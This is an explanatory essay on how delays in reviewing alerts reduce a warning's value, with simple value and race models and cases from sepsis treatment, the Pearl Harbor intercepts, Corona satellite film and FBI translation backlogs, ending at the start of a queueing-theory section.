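# How delays in analysis and review reduce the value of warning signals

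## What is a warning worth, and how does delay reduce it?

A warning signal is recorded information that lets someone prevent or reduce a harm if they read it in time. Much of the recording is now automatic. Companies log every login to their networks, hospitals log patients' vital signs, and AI developers keep records of what their models write and do. Software called a monitor scans these records and raises an alert, or flag, on the few that seem to need attention. A person then has to judge what the alert means. Even if the monitor works perfectly, the harm may happen before anyone reads or understands the alert.

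Suppose that at two o'clock on a Friday morning somebody logs in to a company's network with an employee's stolen password, from a country the employee has never visited, and a monitor raises an alert. If an analyst opens the alert ten minutes later, calls the employee, and gets the account locked by half past two, the intruder has read only a few emails. If the alert waits through the weekend and an analyst opens it three days later, the intruder has already copied the customer database and set up a second account. The alert's wording and the analyst's competence are the same in both cases, so the extra damage comes from the delay.

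### From record to containment

Between the first trace of the intruder and the end of the intrusion lie six stages. The table gives invented times for each.

| Stage | What happens | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The login system writes a record | 0 | 0 |
| Processing | Software copies the record to a central store and puts it in a usable form | 2 min | 2 min |
| Flagging | The monitor checks the record and raises an alert | 1 min | 1 min |
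| Review | The alert waits, then an analyst spends five minutes judging it | 15 min | 3 days 5 min |
| Escalation | The analyst reaches a manager with the authority to lock accounts | 10 min | 10 min |
| Containment | The manager locks the account and ends the session | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | | 30 min | 3 days 20 min |

Lead time is the time between when a signal is recorded and when it is too late to prevent the harm. Suppose for now that copying the database is the only harm, and that it happens nine hours after the login. The lead time is then nine hours, and the warning can prevent the harm only if all the stages together take less than that. If they take half an hour, there is plenty of time left to act, but if they take three days, nothing the analyst does on Monday can prevent the copying.

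Because the test applies to the total delay, speeding up one stage may not help. If engineers cut processing from two minutes to two seconds, the slow version would still end three days late. A quick analyst doesn't help either if the manager who can lock accounts has switched off her phone. Review latency measures one part of the total, the time from when a signal is recorded to when a competent person judges what it means. Here it is 18 minutes in the fast version and a little over three days in the slow one.

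Intelligence officers have long thought about warning in stages like these. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, recounts a CIA study that traced warning from the emergence of a threat through the collection and analysis of signals to the decision about how to react. The study called this a "fragile chain of warning" because a break at any link can cause failure. That image somewhat obscures failure through delay, since a warning can pass through every stage and still arrive after the event if each stage takes somewhat longer than it should.

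Warning analysts treat timeliness as part of the definition of warning. McManis (1983), in *Situation Report on Warning*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reserved the term "warning intelligence" for intelligence that comes early enough to avert or lessen the harm it forecasts. John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said that warning that comes too late "is not warning, it is entertainment" (quoted in Proctor, 2023, *(Re)defining Warning*).

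In the 2024 monograph, Proctor counts a warning as timely when it leaves the people responsible enough time to understand the situation and decide whether and how to act. A 2017 US defence handbook placed "strategic" warning months to years ahead, "operational" warning days to weeks ahead and "tactical" warning hours ahead or less. Proctor declines to set such figures because threats mature at very different speeds. A military attack may unfold over months, while an emerging technology may call for decisions on research and budgets years in advance. Whether a warning is timely therefore depends on how fast the particular threat develops and when the people who must respond have to decide.

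### The value of acting after a delay

Lead time gives a yes or a no. Often it is more useful to know how much a given delay costs, and some simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Let V(t) be the value of acting on an alert at a delay of t hours after the recording:

V(t) = p · L · s(t) − C

Here p is the chance that the alert is true, L is the loss at stake if it is, and s(t) is the share of that loss that action at time t can still avoid. C is the cost of responding, which the company pays whether the alert is true or false. The product p·L is an expected loss, and Proctor describes multiplying likelihood by cost in this way as one way to prioritize threats. The factor s(t) adds the effect of time.

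In the stolen-password example, nine in ten alerts come from employees on holiday, so the probability of a real intrusion is p = 0.1. A real intrusion would cost the company $1 million, and a response costs $10,000 in staff time and lost work. The avoidable share of the loss starts at 1 and halves every 6 hours as the intruder gets further into the network.

| Delay | Share still avoidable | Expected saving | Value of acting |
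|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 30 minutes | 94% | $94,400 | $84,400 |
| 6 hours | 50% | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 12 hours | 25% | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 18 hours | 12.5% | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 24 hours | 6.25% | $6,250 | −$3,750 |
| 72 hours | 0.02% | $24 | −$9,976 |

The warning's value falls to zero after about 20 hours of delay. Most of the loss comes early, with the first hour reducing the value by about $10,900 and the twentieth by about $1,200.

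If h is the time in which s halves, the value reaches zero at t = h · log₂(pL/C), which here is 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 hours. Because of the logarithm, doubling the loss at stake keeps the alert worth acting on for only one more halving time, six hours, as does doubling the chance that it is true. If the intruder works twice as fast, the 20 hours shrinks to 10. A company that is guessing at all of these quantities should therefore take particular care in estimating the intruder's speed. If pL is less than C from the start, which in this example means p is below 1%, the alert does not justify even an immediate response.

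The negative figures are not a reason to leave the intruder alone on Monday, because the formula counts only the original million dollars. An intruder who is still inside can cause a new loss, with its own L and its own timing. The chance p will probably have changed too, since by Monday there may be other signs of a theft.

Halving every six hours is one assumption about s(t). A deadline is the other extreme, where s stays at 1 until some moment and then drops to zero. Suppose the intruder wants the password only to send a bank transfer that leaves at 17:00 and that the bank cannot recall. Acting is then worth $90,000 at any time before 17:00 and −$10,000 afterward. An analyst who knows about the deadline can safely deal with something else first. Under gradual decay, any delay reduces the value of acting, but there is no hour at which reading the alert suddenly becomes pointless.

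Real threats tend to fall somewhere in between. Proctor criticises a US defence model in which the room for decision shrinks steadily as a crisis approaches, because some threats stay at the same distance for years until a single shock brings them close very fast. Such a shock sets a deadline that nobody can see beforehand. Hidden deadlines look like gradual decay when averaged over many cases, although in each case the loss goes from fully avoidable to unavoidable in an instant. If the harm is equally likely to strike in any hour, given that it has not struck yet, the chance of still being in time follows the same kind of halving curve as in the table.

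Delay can also give the analyst time to gather information. McManis pointed out that a warning forecast becomes more reliable as the event approaches, while the time left to use it shrinks. In the formula, p rises while s falls. Suppose the analyst can establish for certain within six hours whether the password alert is true, and will respond only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × ($500,000 − $10,000), or $49,000, against $90,000 for acting at once, so acting at once is better. But if the response means shutting down the whole network at a cost of $80,000, acting at once is worth $20,000 and waiting is worth $42,000. Waiting becomes the better choice when the response costs more than about $55,600.

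This suggests that the case for speed is strongest when the first response causes little disruption, like locking one account. C should also include the effects of false alarms, which use up staff time and may make people slower to believe the next alert. This "cry wolf" problem recurs throughout the literature Proctor reviews.

### Review as a race

The value formula takes the delay as known. In practice neither the harm nor the review comes at a fixed hour, and one can treat them as two runners in a race. Suppose that harm arrives at a constant rate of λ per hour and review at a constant rate of μ per hour, and that neither affects the other. Both waiting times then follow exponential distributions, with averages of 1/λ and 1/μ hours. The probability density of a review at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the harm has not yet happened by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and integrating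 over all times gives

P(review comes first) = ∫₀^∞ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ)

In terms of averages, the chance that review finishes before harm occurs is the mean time to harm divided by the sum of the mean time to harm and the mean time to review. If harm comes after 12 hours on average, review finishes first 92% of the time with a mean review time of 1 hour, 50% with a mean of 12 hours, and 14% with a mean of 72 hours. To reach 99%, the company would have to cut the mean review time to about seven minutes. Review here has to include everything up to containment, because an analyst who understands the alert but cannot reach anyone has not stopped the harm.

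The chance of winning can replace s(t) in the value formula. If p, L and C are the same as before and the company responds to every alert, however late, an alert is worth about $82,300 on average when the mean review time is 1 hour, $40,000 when it is 12 hours and $4,300 when it is 72 hours.

That last figure looks too good, since acting after exactly 72 hours was worth almost minus $10,000 in the earlier table. Nearly all of the difference comes from the spread of the review times, and very little from the slightly slower intruder. When review times are exponential with a mean of 72 hours, analysts still review about 15% of the alerts within 12 hours, and most of those quick reviews finish before the intruder does. If every alert waited exactly 72 hours, review would come first in only 0.25% of cases. The mean review time is therefore not enough to determine the odds that review comes first,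 and most published averages have the same limitation.

Both models leave a lot out, most importantly what people can learn from a record after the harm. A three-day-old alert may be worthless as a warning but still show investigators how the intruder got in. The models also treat each alert in isolation, although real alerts wait in a backlog that can grow quickly. They assume that the analyst judges correctly even when hurried, and that containment works. They also treat C as fixed, but it may rise with delay, since after three days of access the company may have to rebuild machines instead of resetting a password.

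Against an intelligent opponent, the weakest assumption is probably that review time and attack time are independent. An intruder can choose a holiday weekend because review is slow then, and one who notices an analyst looking around may speed up. Either action makes the true chance that review finishes first lower than μ/(μ+λ).

### A measured case: antibiotics in sepsis

All the figures so far are invented, but doctors have tried to measure whether harm rises with delay in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its early signs are ambiguous, its treatment includes antibiotics, and hospitals record the times.

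Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied hospitals under a 2013 New York State rule that required them to follow a sepsis protocol and report what they did and when. Within three hours, staff had to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance whose blood level helps show how ill the patient is) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. The researchers analysed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals from April 2014 to June 2016. They compared deaths in hospital by the number of hours since the protocol began, adjusting for age, other illnesses and the severity of the sepsis.

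Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.06). Patients who received antibiotics in hours 3 to 12 had 14% higher odds of dying than those who received them within three hours. Mortality was about 3 percentage points higher when staff completed all three steps only at six hours than when they finished within the first hour. In the group as a whole, 22.8% of patients died. The time taken to give intravenous fluids showed no such association. This slope is much gentler than the one in the password example. It also doesn't quite measure s(t), because nobody knows how many of the patients immediate treatment would have saved.

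The larger caveat is that these data are observational. Nobody assigned patients at random to wait, so those who waited may have differed from the others in ways the records do not capture. Seymour and colleagues estimated that a hidden difference could explain away their result only if it were at least twice as common among patients treated later as among those treated an hour earlier, and raised the odds of death more than 1.35 times. That offers some reassurance, though it does not replace a trial. They also warned against concluding that fluids can wait, because sicker patients tend to get fluids sooner and are also more likely to die, which could hide a benefit from giving them early.

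*Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covers 15,317 emergency patients treated between 1998 and 2022. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of the rest. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the early group's hazard of death was only about 6% lower, so most of the raw gap seems to come from differences in which patients were treated quickly. Risk was lowest when antibiotics were given at around half an hour, stayed fairly low up to about three hours, and rose more noticeably after that. This pattern fits neither a sharp deadline nor a benefit that halves at regular intervals.

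A warning may also lose value faster for some patients than for others. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, a prospective study of 3,035 patients, found that antibiotics within an hour were associated with 34% lower odds of death among patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which blood pressure collapses. Among patients without shock, the odds were 15% lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap widely, so this is at most a hint that delay matters more in shock. Seymour and colleagues also found a stronger link between delay and death among patients who needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure.

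*Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, an analysis of patients from several hospitals, reports no association between each hour of delay in treatment and mortality, and no significant benefit from treatment within one hour or within three. A more recent review of antibiotic choice, *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*, still describes the relationship between timing and death as controversial. On balance, the evidence suggests that delay does some harm, most likely in the sickest patients, but it does not support a precise estimate of the harm per hour for all patients.

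Clinical practice has moved in a direction the value formula would suggest. As *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* explains, the international guidelines tie the timing of antibiotics to the probability of sepsis and the presence of shock, which correspond roughly to p and to how much the patient stands to lose by waiting. The same study used software to sort patients by similar criteria. At one site, 23.2% of patients with probable sepsis and likely shock died or went into hospice care, compared with 5.0% of those with probable sepsis and unlikely shock.

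The latest edition of the guidelines moves further in this direction. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*, Kathryn Pendleton, director of an intensive care unit at the University of Minnesota, said the new edition had "backed off a bit" from insisting on antibiotics within the first hour. Doctors should still give antibiotics when sepsis is definite, but if there is a reasonable chance that the patient does not have it, they may run some tests and look again, much as the analyst might spend six hours checking before shutting down a network.

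## What did late analysis cost intelligence services?

Hospitals treat enough sepsis patients for researchers to estimate, at least roughly, the harm an hour's delay does. Intelligence services have far fewer disasters to compare, and they usually keep the records secret. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is an exception. Seven official inquiries and then a committee of Congress examined it. For many intercepted messages, the published files give the day the sender wrote the message and the day an American finished translating it.

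### The Honolulu consulate's messages

At 7:55 a.m. on 7 December 1941, more than 300 planes from six Japanese aircraft carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) counted 3,435 casualties, along with 188 planes and 15 ships lost or badly damaged. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher for more than a year. The committee asked why the attack was possible "with some of the finest intelligence available in our history" (quoted in HistoryNet).

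Some of that intelligence concerned the Japanese consulate in Honolulu. The consul general, Nagao Kita, used commercial radio companies to send Tokyo coded telegrams about the ships in the harbour. Magic was the American name for intelligence from decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the committee's findings by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, counts the consulate's espionage messages as part of Magic.

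Several people had to handle an intercepted telegram before anyone could read it. Operators at Fort Shafter, an Army post a few miles from the harbour, recorded the signal and forwarded it to Washington undecrypted. At least one crucial telegram seems to have gone by mail. The Army's San Francisco station could deliver an intercept within hours by teletype, a machine that sends text over a wire. The Navy also relied on the mail, sending routine Japanese messages home in about one package a week, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. It had its own codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, under Lieutenant Commander Joseph Rochefort, but their orders were to work on Japanese naval signals and leave diplomatic traffic to Washington.

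In Washington the Army and Navy took alternate days' traffic and ranked it largely by cipher. Purple, a machine cipher that carried Japan's most important diplomatic messages, came first. Kita mostly used lesser systems called J-19 and PA-K2, and a very simple code called LA for trivial matters. Few people were available to do this work. Laurence Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking section, complained in 1940 that he had 55 people for 75 authorized posts. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, explained that finding suitable people was a bigger obstacle than money, since many reservists did not want to leave civilian jobs before full mobilization.

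The main record of what happened next is *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, a chapter from the report of the Navy's 1945 Hewitt Inquiry, available on ibiblio. The chapter and the translations give these dates for messages between Tokyo and Honolulu.

| Message | Sent | Translated | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's request for ships by area of the harbour | 24 Sept | 9 Oct | 15 |
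| Honolulu's letter codes for the berths | 29 Sept | 10 Oct | 11 |
| Tokyo's request for ship reports twice a week | 15 Nov | 3 Dec | 18 |
| Tokyo's request for ships in further areas | 18 Nov | 5 Dec | 17 |
| Honolulu's report on ships at anchor and destroyers' courses | 18 Nov | 6 Dec | 18 |
| Honolulu's report on planes, guns and patrols | 28 Nov | 8 Dec | 10 |
| Tokyo's request for reports even when no ships moved | 29 Nov | 5 Dec | 6 |
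| Tokyo's questions about balloons and nets | 2 Dec | 30 Dec | 28 |
| Honolulu's plan for signalling with lights and bonfires | 3 Dec | 11 Dec | 8 |
| Honolulu's two reports on defences and ships | 6 Dec | 8 Dec | 2 |

Messages between Tokyo and the Japanese embassy in Washington moved much faster. On 22 November the foreign minister gave his ambassadors a final date for reaching an agreement with the United States, and the Army translated the message the same day. The cipher does not explain the whole difference, since a Purple message from Tokyo to Nanking took 12 days and one to Manila took six. The translators seem to have put the negotiations in Washington ahead of everything else, regardless of cipher. That was a sensible choice for learning whether war was coming, but a poor one for learning where.

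### A request that somebody read in time

The September request later became known as the "bomb plot" message because it divided the harbour into a plot, or grid. Toyoda (1941), then Japan's foreign minister, told Kita to report ships by area and, if possible, to note when two or more vessels lay alongside the same wharf. The areas ran from Area A, between Ford Island and the Arsenal, to Area E, the West Loch and its approaches. Kita (1941) replied with a set of letter codes, such as KS for the repair dock and FV for the moorings near Ford Island. An attacker could use such reports to plan which ships to target and from which direction.

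The Army finished translating Toyoda's request 59 days before the attack, after translation had taken up 15 of the 74 days available. Immediate translation would have given Washington only two more weeks on top of the two months it already had. The failure was in distribution, because nobody used those two months to send the message to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the general practice of keeping Magic in Washington to a desire to protect the source and to leave the evaluation of diplomatic material to officials there. No rule in either service forbade sending Magic to commanders overseas.

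Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the most influential explanation of why nobody in Washington saw what the request meant. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around it "noise". She argued that the United States had plenty of signals, but that there was so much noise that officials could pick them out only after the attack.

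The dates and contents of other intercepts support her. In the first half of November, translators also worked through messages about ships and planes at Manila and Seattle. In one, the Japanese naval staff asked about the state of Manila's airports and the number and types of planes, warships and other equipment there. Japanese consuls watched San Francisco too, so interest in Pearl Harbor looked like ordinary espionage. Toyoda had also told Kita that he could abbreviate as much as he liked, so an officer could take the grid as a way to shorten telegrams. One can object that the grid concerned each ship's position inside one harbour, a level of detail with few uses outside an attack or sabotage. That objection seems strong today, but today's readers see the message after it has been singled out as important.

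Wohlstetter's argument about noise fits the September request much better than the messages of early December. Officials can overlook a translated message among many others, but they have no chance to read one that nobody has translated. Noise still contributed indirectly, because the volume of traffic was one reason the codebreakers had to rank messages.

### The messages of early December

On 2 December Tokyo told the consulate that the presence in port of warships, aircraft carriers and cruisers was now "of utmost importance" and asked for daily reports. It also asked Kita whether there were observation balloons above Pearl Harbor, or signs that any would be put up, and whether the warships had anti-mine nets. Balloons would obstruct low-flying planes and nets would obstruct underwater weapons, so these questions pointed more clearly to an attack than a request to count ships would have.

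Operators at Fort Shafter intercepted the message almost within sight of the fleet it concerned, but nobody there could read it. According to a note on the Army's translation, in a copy released by NSA, the message reached Washington on 23 December. The translation is dated 30 December. Transport took 21 days and processing another seven, and either delay alone exceeded the warning's five-day lead time. A teletype line from Hawaii would have removed only the transport delay, so the Army would also have had to give consular messages higher priority. The week of processing may overstate how long the Army would have needed in early December, because the United States was at war by the time the message arrived and the consulate's messages were out of date. Still, every other message from Tokyo in the table took at least six days.

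The plan of 3 December for secret signals reached American codebreakers by two routes and was delayed on both. Kita proposed to report ship departures with lights in beach houses, a sailboat, small advertisements on a local radio station and, if those failed, bonfires. An Army station at Fort Hunt, Virginia, intercepted the telegram. A Navy translator in Washington, Mrs Edgers, had a rough English version before one o'clock on Saturday, 6 December. She believed somebody showed it that afternoon to Lieutenant Commander Alvin Kramer, who distributed the Navy's translations, but he did not remember this. The Navy apparently put off further work because its staff were busy with Japan's reply to the American proposals, which was arriving in 14 parts. The final translation is dated 11 December.

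The other copy was in Honolulu. For months the cable companies had refused to give the local naval intelligence officer, Captain Mayfield, any of the consulate's telegrams, because the law forbade it. Mayfield finally raised the matter with David Sarnoff, the president of the radio company RCA, and on 5 December RCA handed over some of the telegrams that Kita had sent on the 3rd and 4th. Rochefort's team had not been working on diplomatic codes, but they started on the telegrams at once. They read the easiest ones first, and before the attack they had read only those in plain language and in LA, the simplest code. These concerned unimportant matters, such as the departure of a transport ship and the cost of sending families home to Japan. The signalling plan was in another code, PA-K2, and the team did not break it until 10 December.

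Two telegrams of 6 December came closest to a direct warning. Kita filed the first at 12:58 p.m. Honolulu time, almost 19 hours before the attack. He reported that he had found no preparations for balloons near the harbour, that he was investigating the absence of torpedo nets, and that there was probably "considerable opportunity left" for a surprise attack. In the second, sent at 6:01 p.m., almost 14 hours before the attack, he listed the ships in port, noted that the carriers had left, and added that the fleet's planes did not seem to be flying reconnaissance. A copy of the second telegram is among the Joint Committee's exhibits.

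The Army's San Francisco station sent Kita's two messages to Washington by teletype, so transmission did not cause the delay. According to Safford, codebreakers could have decrypted the longer one in about an hour and a half and the shorter one in less than an hour. The Army translated them on Monday, 8 December. Kita had filed the first at 6:28 p.m. Washington time on Saturday, when the Navy's codebreakers were busy with the Japanese reply, which occupied them until about 9 p.m. He sent the second at 11:30 p.m. Washington time. Reading both in time would have required a night shift with instructions to look at consular traffic, and an official willing to wake someone.

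A timely translation would also have had to be accurate. Joseph Finnegan, who joined Rochefort's team a few days after the attack, translated the longer telegram and rendered the sentence about a surprise attack as "The whole matter seems to have been dropped." He later admitted the mistake. Even if it had arrived in time, on Saturday evening, a translation with that error would have left out the most alarming thing Kita wrote.

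Translators did not reach other useful messages until after the attack. On 8 December they finished translating a military report from Honolulu, also in the exhibits of the Joint Committee, that located a cruiser and one or two destroyers near the harbour mouth. The same day they finished an instruction from Togo (1941), Toyoda's successor, to report when the largest warships entered or left and how long they stayed at anchor. He explained that if reports came only weekly, a battleship could travel far before Tokyo heard of it. On 16 December translators finished a report by Kita on the fleet's habits, including which days of the week its submarines went out.

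### The last morning, and what earlier reading could have changed

The last message to be delayed was in Purple, so it had the highest priority. On 7 December Tokyo told its ambassador in Washington to deliver the Japanese reply at exactly 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The Navy had decrypted the instruction before seven that morning, but the text was still in Japanese. The Navy had no translator on duty on a Sunday, so it sent the text to the Army, which returned a translation sometime between nine and 10:20. Kramer took it to Admiral Stark at about half past ten, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, then wrote a warning to commanders in the Pacific. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, so the warning went by commercial cable. It reached the Army's signal officer there at 11:45 local time, nearly four hours after the first bombs fell.

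The absence of one translator may have delayed translation by up to three of the six and a half hours between decryption and attack. The Hewitt Inquiry accepts that several hours' notice may have been lost, but calls it speculative whether a faster translation would have got Marshall's warning to the commanders in time, or what they would have done with it. That caution seems right for the one o'clock message, which did not mention Hawaii.

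The case for faster analysis is stronger for the consular messages, because they would have pointed to Pearl Harbor as a target. Kimmel already knew that war was near. On 27 November he had received a dispatch described in its opening line as a "war warning", but it listed the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula in Thailand and Borneo as the likely targets. Intercepts about balloons, nets and the absence of air patrols at Pearl Harbor would have made an attack there seem more likely. Manning the anti-aircraft guns and keeping planes in the air for a few days would have been a small burden compared with losing battleships. These measures would have been at least possible if Kimmel had received the message of 2 December by the 4th or 5th.

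Earlier translations could have helped only if they had left Washington, which the September request never did, and then reached the right people in Hawaii. Admiral Bellinger, who commanded the fleet's patrol planes, testified that he never saw or heard about the war warning. Officials in Hawaii also failed to interpret one item that they did have in time. On about 5 December the FBI recorded a telephone call in which a man named Mori discussed searchlights, aircraft flights and flowers with someone in Japan. General Walter Short, the Army commander, received the transcript on the evening of the 6th. A naval intelligence officer had arranged to listen to the recording but did so only after the attack. Earlier reading would probably have given the defenders a better chance, though nobody can say how much better.

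Some messages went unread for far longer. American codebreakers could not read Japan's naval codes in late 1941 and had to infer ship movements from patterns in radio traffic. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes a collection of naval messages from that autumn that Navy staff decrypted and translated only during the congressional investigation, about four years later. One of them, dated 27 November 1941, went from Imperial Headquarters to the Striking Force, the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor. The officer who supplied the Navy's evidence to the committee does not appear to have received these translations. Nobody could have read the messages in 1941 simply by getting to them sooner, so the four-year delay was not an ordinary backlog.

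### Film that had to come back from orbit

Like the mailed intercepts of 1941, pictures from the early spy satellites had to travel as physical objects. From 1960 to 1972 the American Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union and other countries on film. The exposed film wound onto a spool inside a capsule. The satellite released the capsule, a small rocket slowed it until it fell out of orbit, and a parachute opened in the lower atmosphere. An Air Force plane trailing hooks caught the parachute over the Pacific near Hawaii. Other aircraft carried the film to the United States, where Eastman Kodak developed it and interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington searched it frame by frame.

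Pictures could be days old before interpreters received the film. If a capsule collected pictures for nine days and took three more to reach an interpreter, a photograph from the first day would be 12 days old when someone saw it, and one from the last day would be three days old. The average would be seven and a half days. Interpreters could save a few hours by working through the night, but most of the delay occurred before the film reached them. Bringing the capsule down early would have provided fresher pictures but left some film unused, and each late Corona satellite had only two capsules.

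The delay mattered little for counting missile silos, which took years to build, but it mattered more for tracking troops, who move faster. During the spring and summer of 1968, the Soviet Union put growing pressure on Czechoslovakia, whose Communist government had begun to reform. The United States launched a Corona satellite on 7 August, and Soviet and allied troops invaded on the night of 20–21 August. Historians of the satellite programme usually say that film recovered before the invasion showed no clear sign of it, while film recovered afterwards showed troops and aircraft massed for the attack. The delay came from transport, including the film's wait in orbit.

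Even if those pictures had been available a few days earlier, Washington was unlikely to send troops to Prague. A clearer warning might have allowed diplomatic protests before the invasion, and it would have spared President Lyndon Johnson an embarrassment, since the White House had planned to announce on 21 August that he would visit the Soviet Union for arms talks. American officials already knew from other sources that large numbers of Soviet forces were positioned around Czechoslovakia. They were uncertain whether Soviet leaders would use those forces, and photographs could not resolve that uncertainty.

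Later writers on warning do list the invasion as a failure. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) includes it among the major surprises that American intelligence did not warn of effectively. The editor's preface to *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) lists it among the perceived warning failures that Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for three decades, had seen first-hand. Davis generally attributes such surprises to analysts' fixed ideas and policymakers' reluctance to take costly precautions on weak evidence, which have little to do with film. Like McManis, he sees a trade-off between warning early and having hard evidence.

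Pictures from the KH-11 satellite, which the United States launched on 19 December 1976, could reach an interpreter within minutes or hours of exposure, compared with days or weeks for film satellites. Its telescope focused light onto electronic detectors instead of film, and the satellite sent the resulting signals through a relay satellite to a ground station near Washington. Officials showed the first pictures to President Jimmy Carter on 21 January 1977, the day after his inauguration. Clouds and the satellite's orbit still limited when it could photograph a particular place.

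Film satellites kept flying into the 1980s because they could photograph very large areas in fine detail. For urgent questions, however, returning the film was no longer the main source of delay, and the later failures that Davis reviews had other causes. In May 1998 American analysts did not foresee that India's new government would quickly keep its campaign promise to resume nuclear tests. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the inquiry, criticised analysts for assuming that Indian leaders would weigh risks as Americans would, and acknowledged that intelligence agencies had too few resources for collection and analysis after the Cold War. Faster transmission would not have corrected the analysts' assumption, and it makes the shortage of resources for analysis worse if pictures arrive faster than people can study them.

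### Untranslated recordings before and after September 2001

On 10 September 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collected two messages between people abroad whom it suspected of links to terrorism. Press reports the following year quoted their key phrases as "The match is about to begin" and "Tomorrow is zero hour". Al-Qaeda's hijackers struck New York and Washington the next morning, less than a day after the messages were collected. NSA linguists translated them on 12 September, so the delay in translation alone took up all the time available for a warning.

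These intercepts were translated too late to serve as a warning, but they also contained little detail. General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the joint congressional inquiry that they gave no details of the time, place or nature of an attack and did not suggest that aircraft would be used as weapons. The inquiry also found that between May and July 2001 the NSA had reported at least 33 communications that suggested an imminent attack, none of them specific. In the earlier formula, translating the intercepts on the evening of the 10th would have raised s, the share of the loss still avoidable, but p would have stayed low for any particular target. Officials could have put airports, embassies and military bases on alert, as they had at times that summer, but the two phrases probably would not have led anyone to the right four flights.

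Davis, writing a year after the attacks, concluded that at least some individual surprise attacks are inevitable and that analysts will often have to warn without a "smoking gun" report. Quick translation therefore can't prevent every surprise attack, but it is still useful because a recording waiting to be translated might contain a name or an address.

A July 2004 audit by the Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI had roughly 120,000 hours of unreviewed recordings, made since September 2001, in languages it associated mainly with terrorism. It had about 370,000 more hours in languages it associated mainly with counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 60 years to get through the first group, not counting time for translation.

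Money was no longer the main constraint. The program's budget had grown from about $21.5 million in 2001 to nearly $70 million in 2004, and the number of linguists from 883 to 1,214, but surveillance grew faster. New linguists had to pass language tests and a security investigation, which together took more than a year, and people who spoke the rarest languages often had foreign ties that complicated their clearance. The auditors also found that the recording software deleted old sessions when storage filled up. At three of the eight offices tested, it might have deleted al-Qaeda recordings that nobody had reviewed. Investigators also can't use a deleted recording as evidence later.

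FBI officials disputed the size of the backlog, arguing that the totals included duplicate recordings and other material that did not need review. They put the real counterterrorism backlog in April 2004 at 4,086 hours, about one-thirtieth of the Inspector General's figure. A follow-up audit in July 2005 used the FBI's narrower count and still found that the backlog had roughly doubled, to 8,354 hours by March 2005. The average time to hire a contract linguist had risen to 16 months.

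In October 2009 the Inspector General reported that FBI staff had not reviewed 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio collected between 2003 and 2008, or a quarter. Most of this came from counterintelligence cases. Hiring a contract linguist now took about 19 months, and the FBI had slightly fewer linguists than in 2005. The FBI again objected that the figures overstated the problem. Both sides may have had a point, since the auditors were measuring how much audio nobody had heard and the FBI was estimating how much of it mattered. But the FBI could not be sure a recording was unimportant until someone had listened to at least part of it, unless it was silent or an exact duplicate.

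None of the three audits traced a particular attack to an unreviewed recording, so their totals cannot be converted into lives or money lost. An hour of audio may contain a plan for next week, evidence about a spy who will stay in place for years, or nothing. A count of hours does not measure how many of those plans could still be prevented by the time a linguist listened to the recordings.

### Transport, skills and priorities

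Slow transport is the easiest of these causes to see and to fix. Once someone has bought the equipment, every later message or picture moves faster, even if it then waits for a translator, as the consular telegrams sent by teletype did.

A shortage of skilled people is harder to fix, because training and vetting take longer than most warnings last. The Navy in 1940 and the FBI after 2001 both had posts they could not fill. A service can quickly change when its existing staff work. Putting one translator on duty on a Sunday morning would have required little extra work from the Navy, whereas clearing the FBI's backlog of recordings would have taken decades of additional labour.

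When there is a shortage, priorities determine which messages wait, and those priorities can be wrong even when everybody works hard. After 2001 the FBI gave counterterrorism precedence over counterintelligence, which is reasonable if terrorist plots develop faster than spy cases. In 1941 the codebreakers ranked messages largely by cipher, assuming that Japanese officials would put their most important secrets in their best one. That was mostly true for diplomacy. But Kita reported the whereabouts of American battleships in PA-K2, a lower-ranked cipher, and Tokyo may not have considered them much of a diplomatic secret.

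## Why does a review backlog build up so fast?

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how a backlog like the FBI's can grow even as the bureau adds staff. It began with Agner Krarup Erlang's models of incoming calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and the same formulas describe alerts waiting for an analyst.

### Arrival rate, review rate and Little's law

The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of alerts that arrive each day. (λ stood for the rate of harm in the race between review and harm, but from here on it means the arrival rate.) The review rate, μ, is the number of alerts a team could clear in a day if it always had one to work on. The utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of its time the team spends reviewing.

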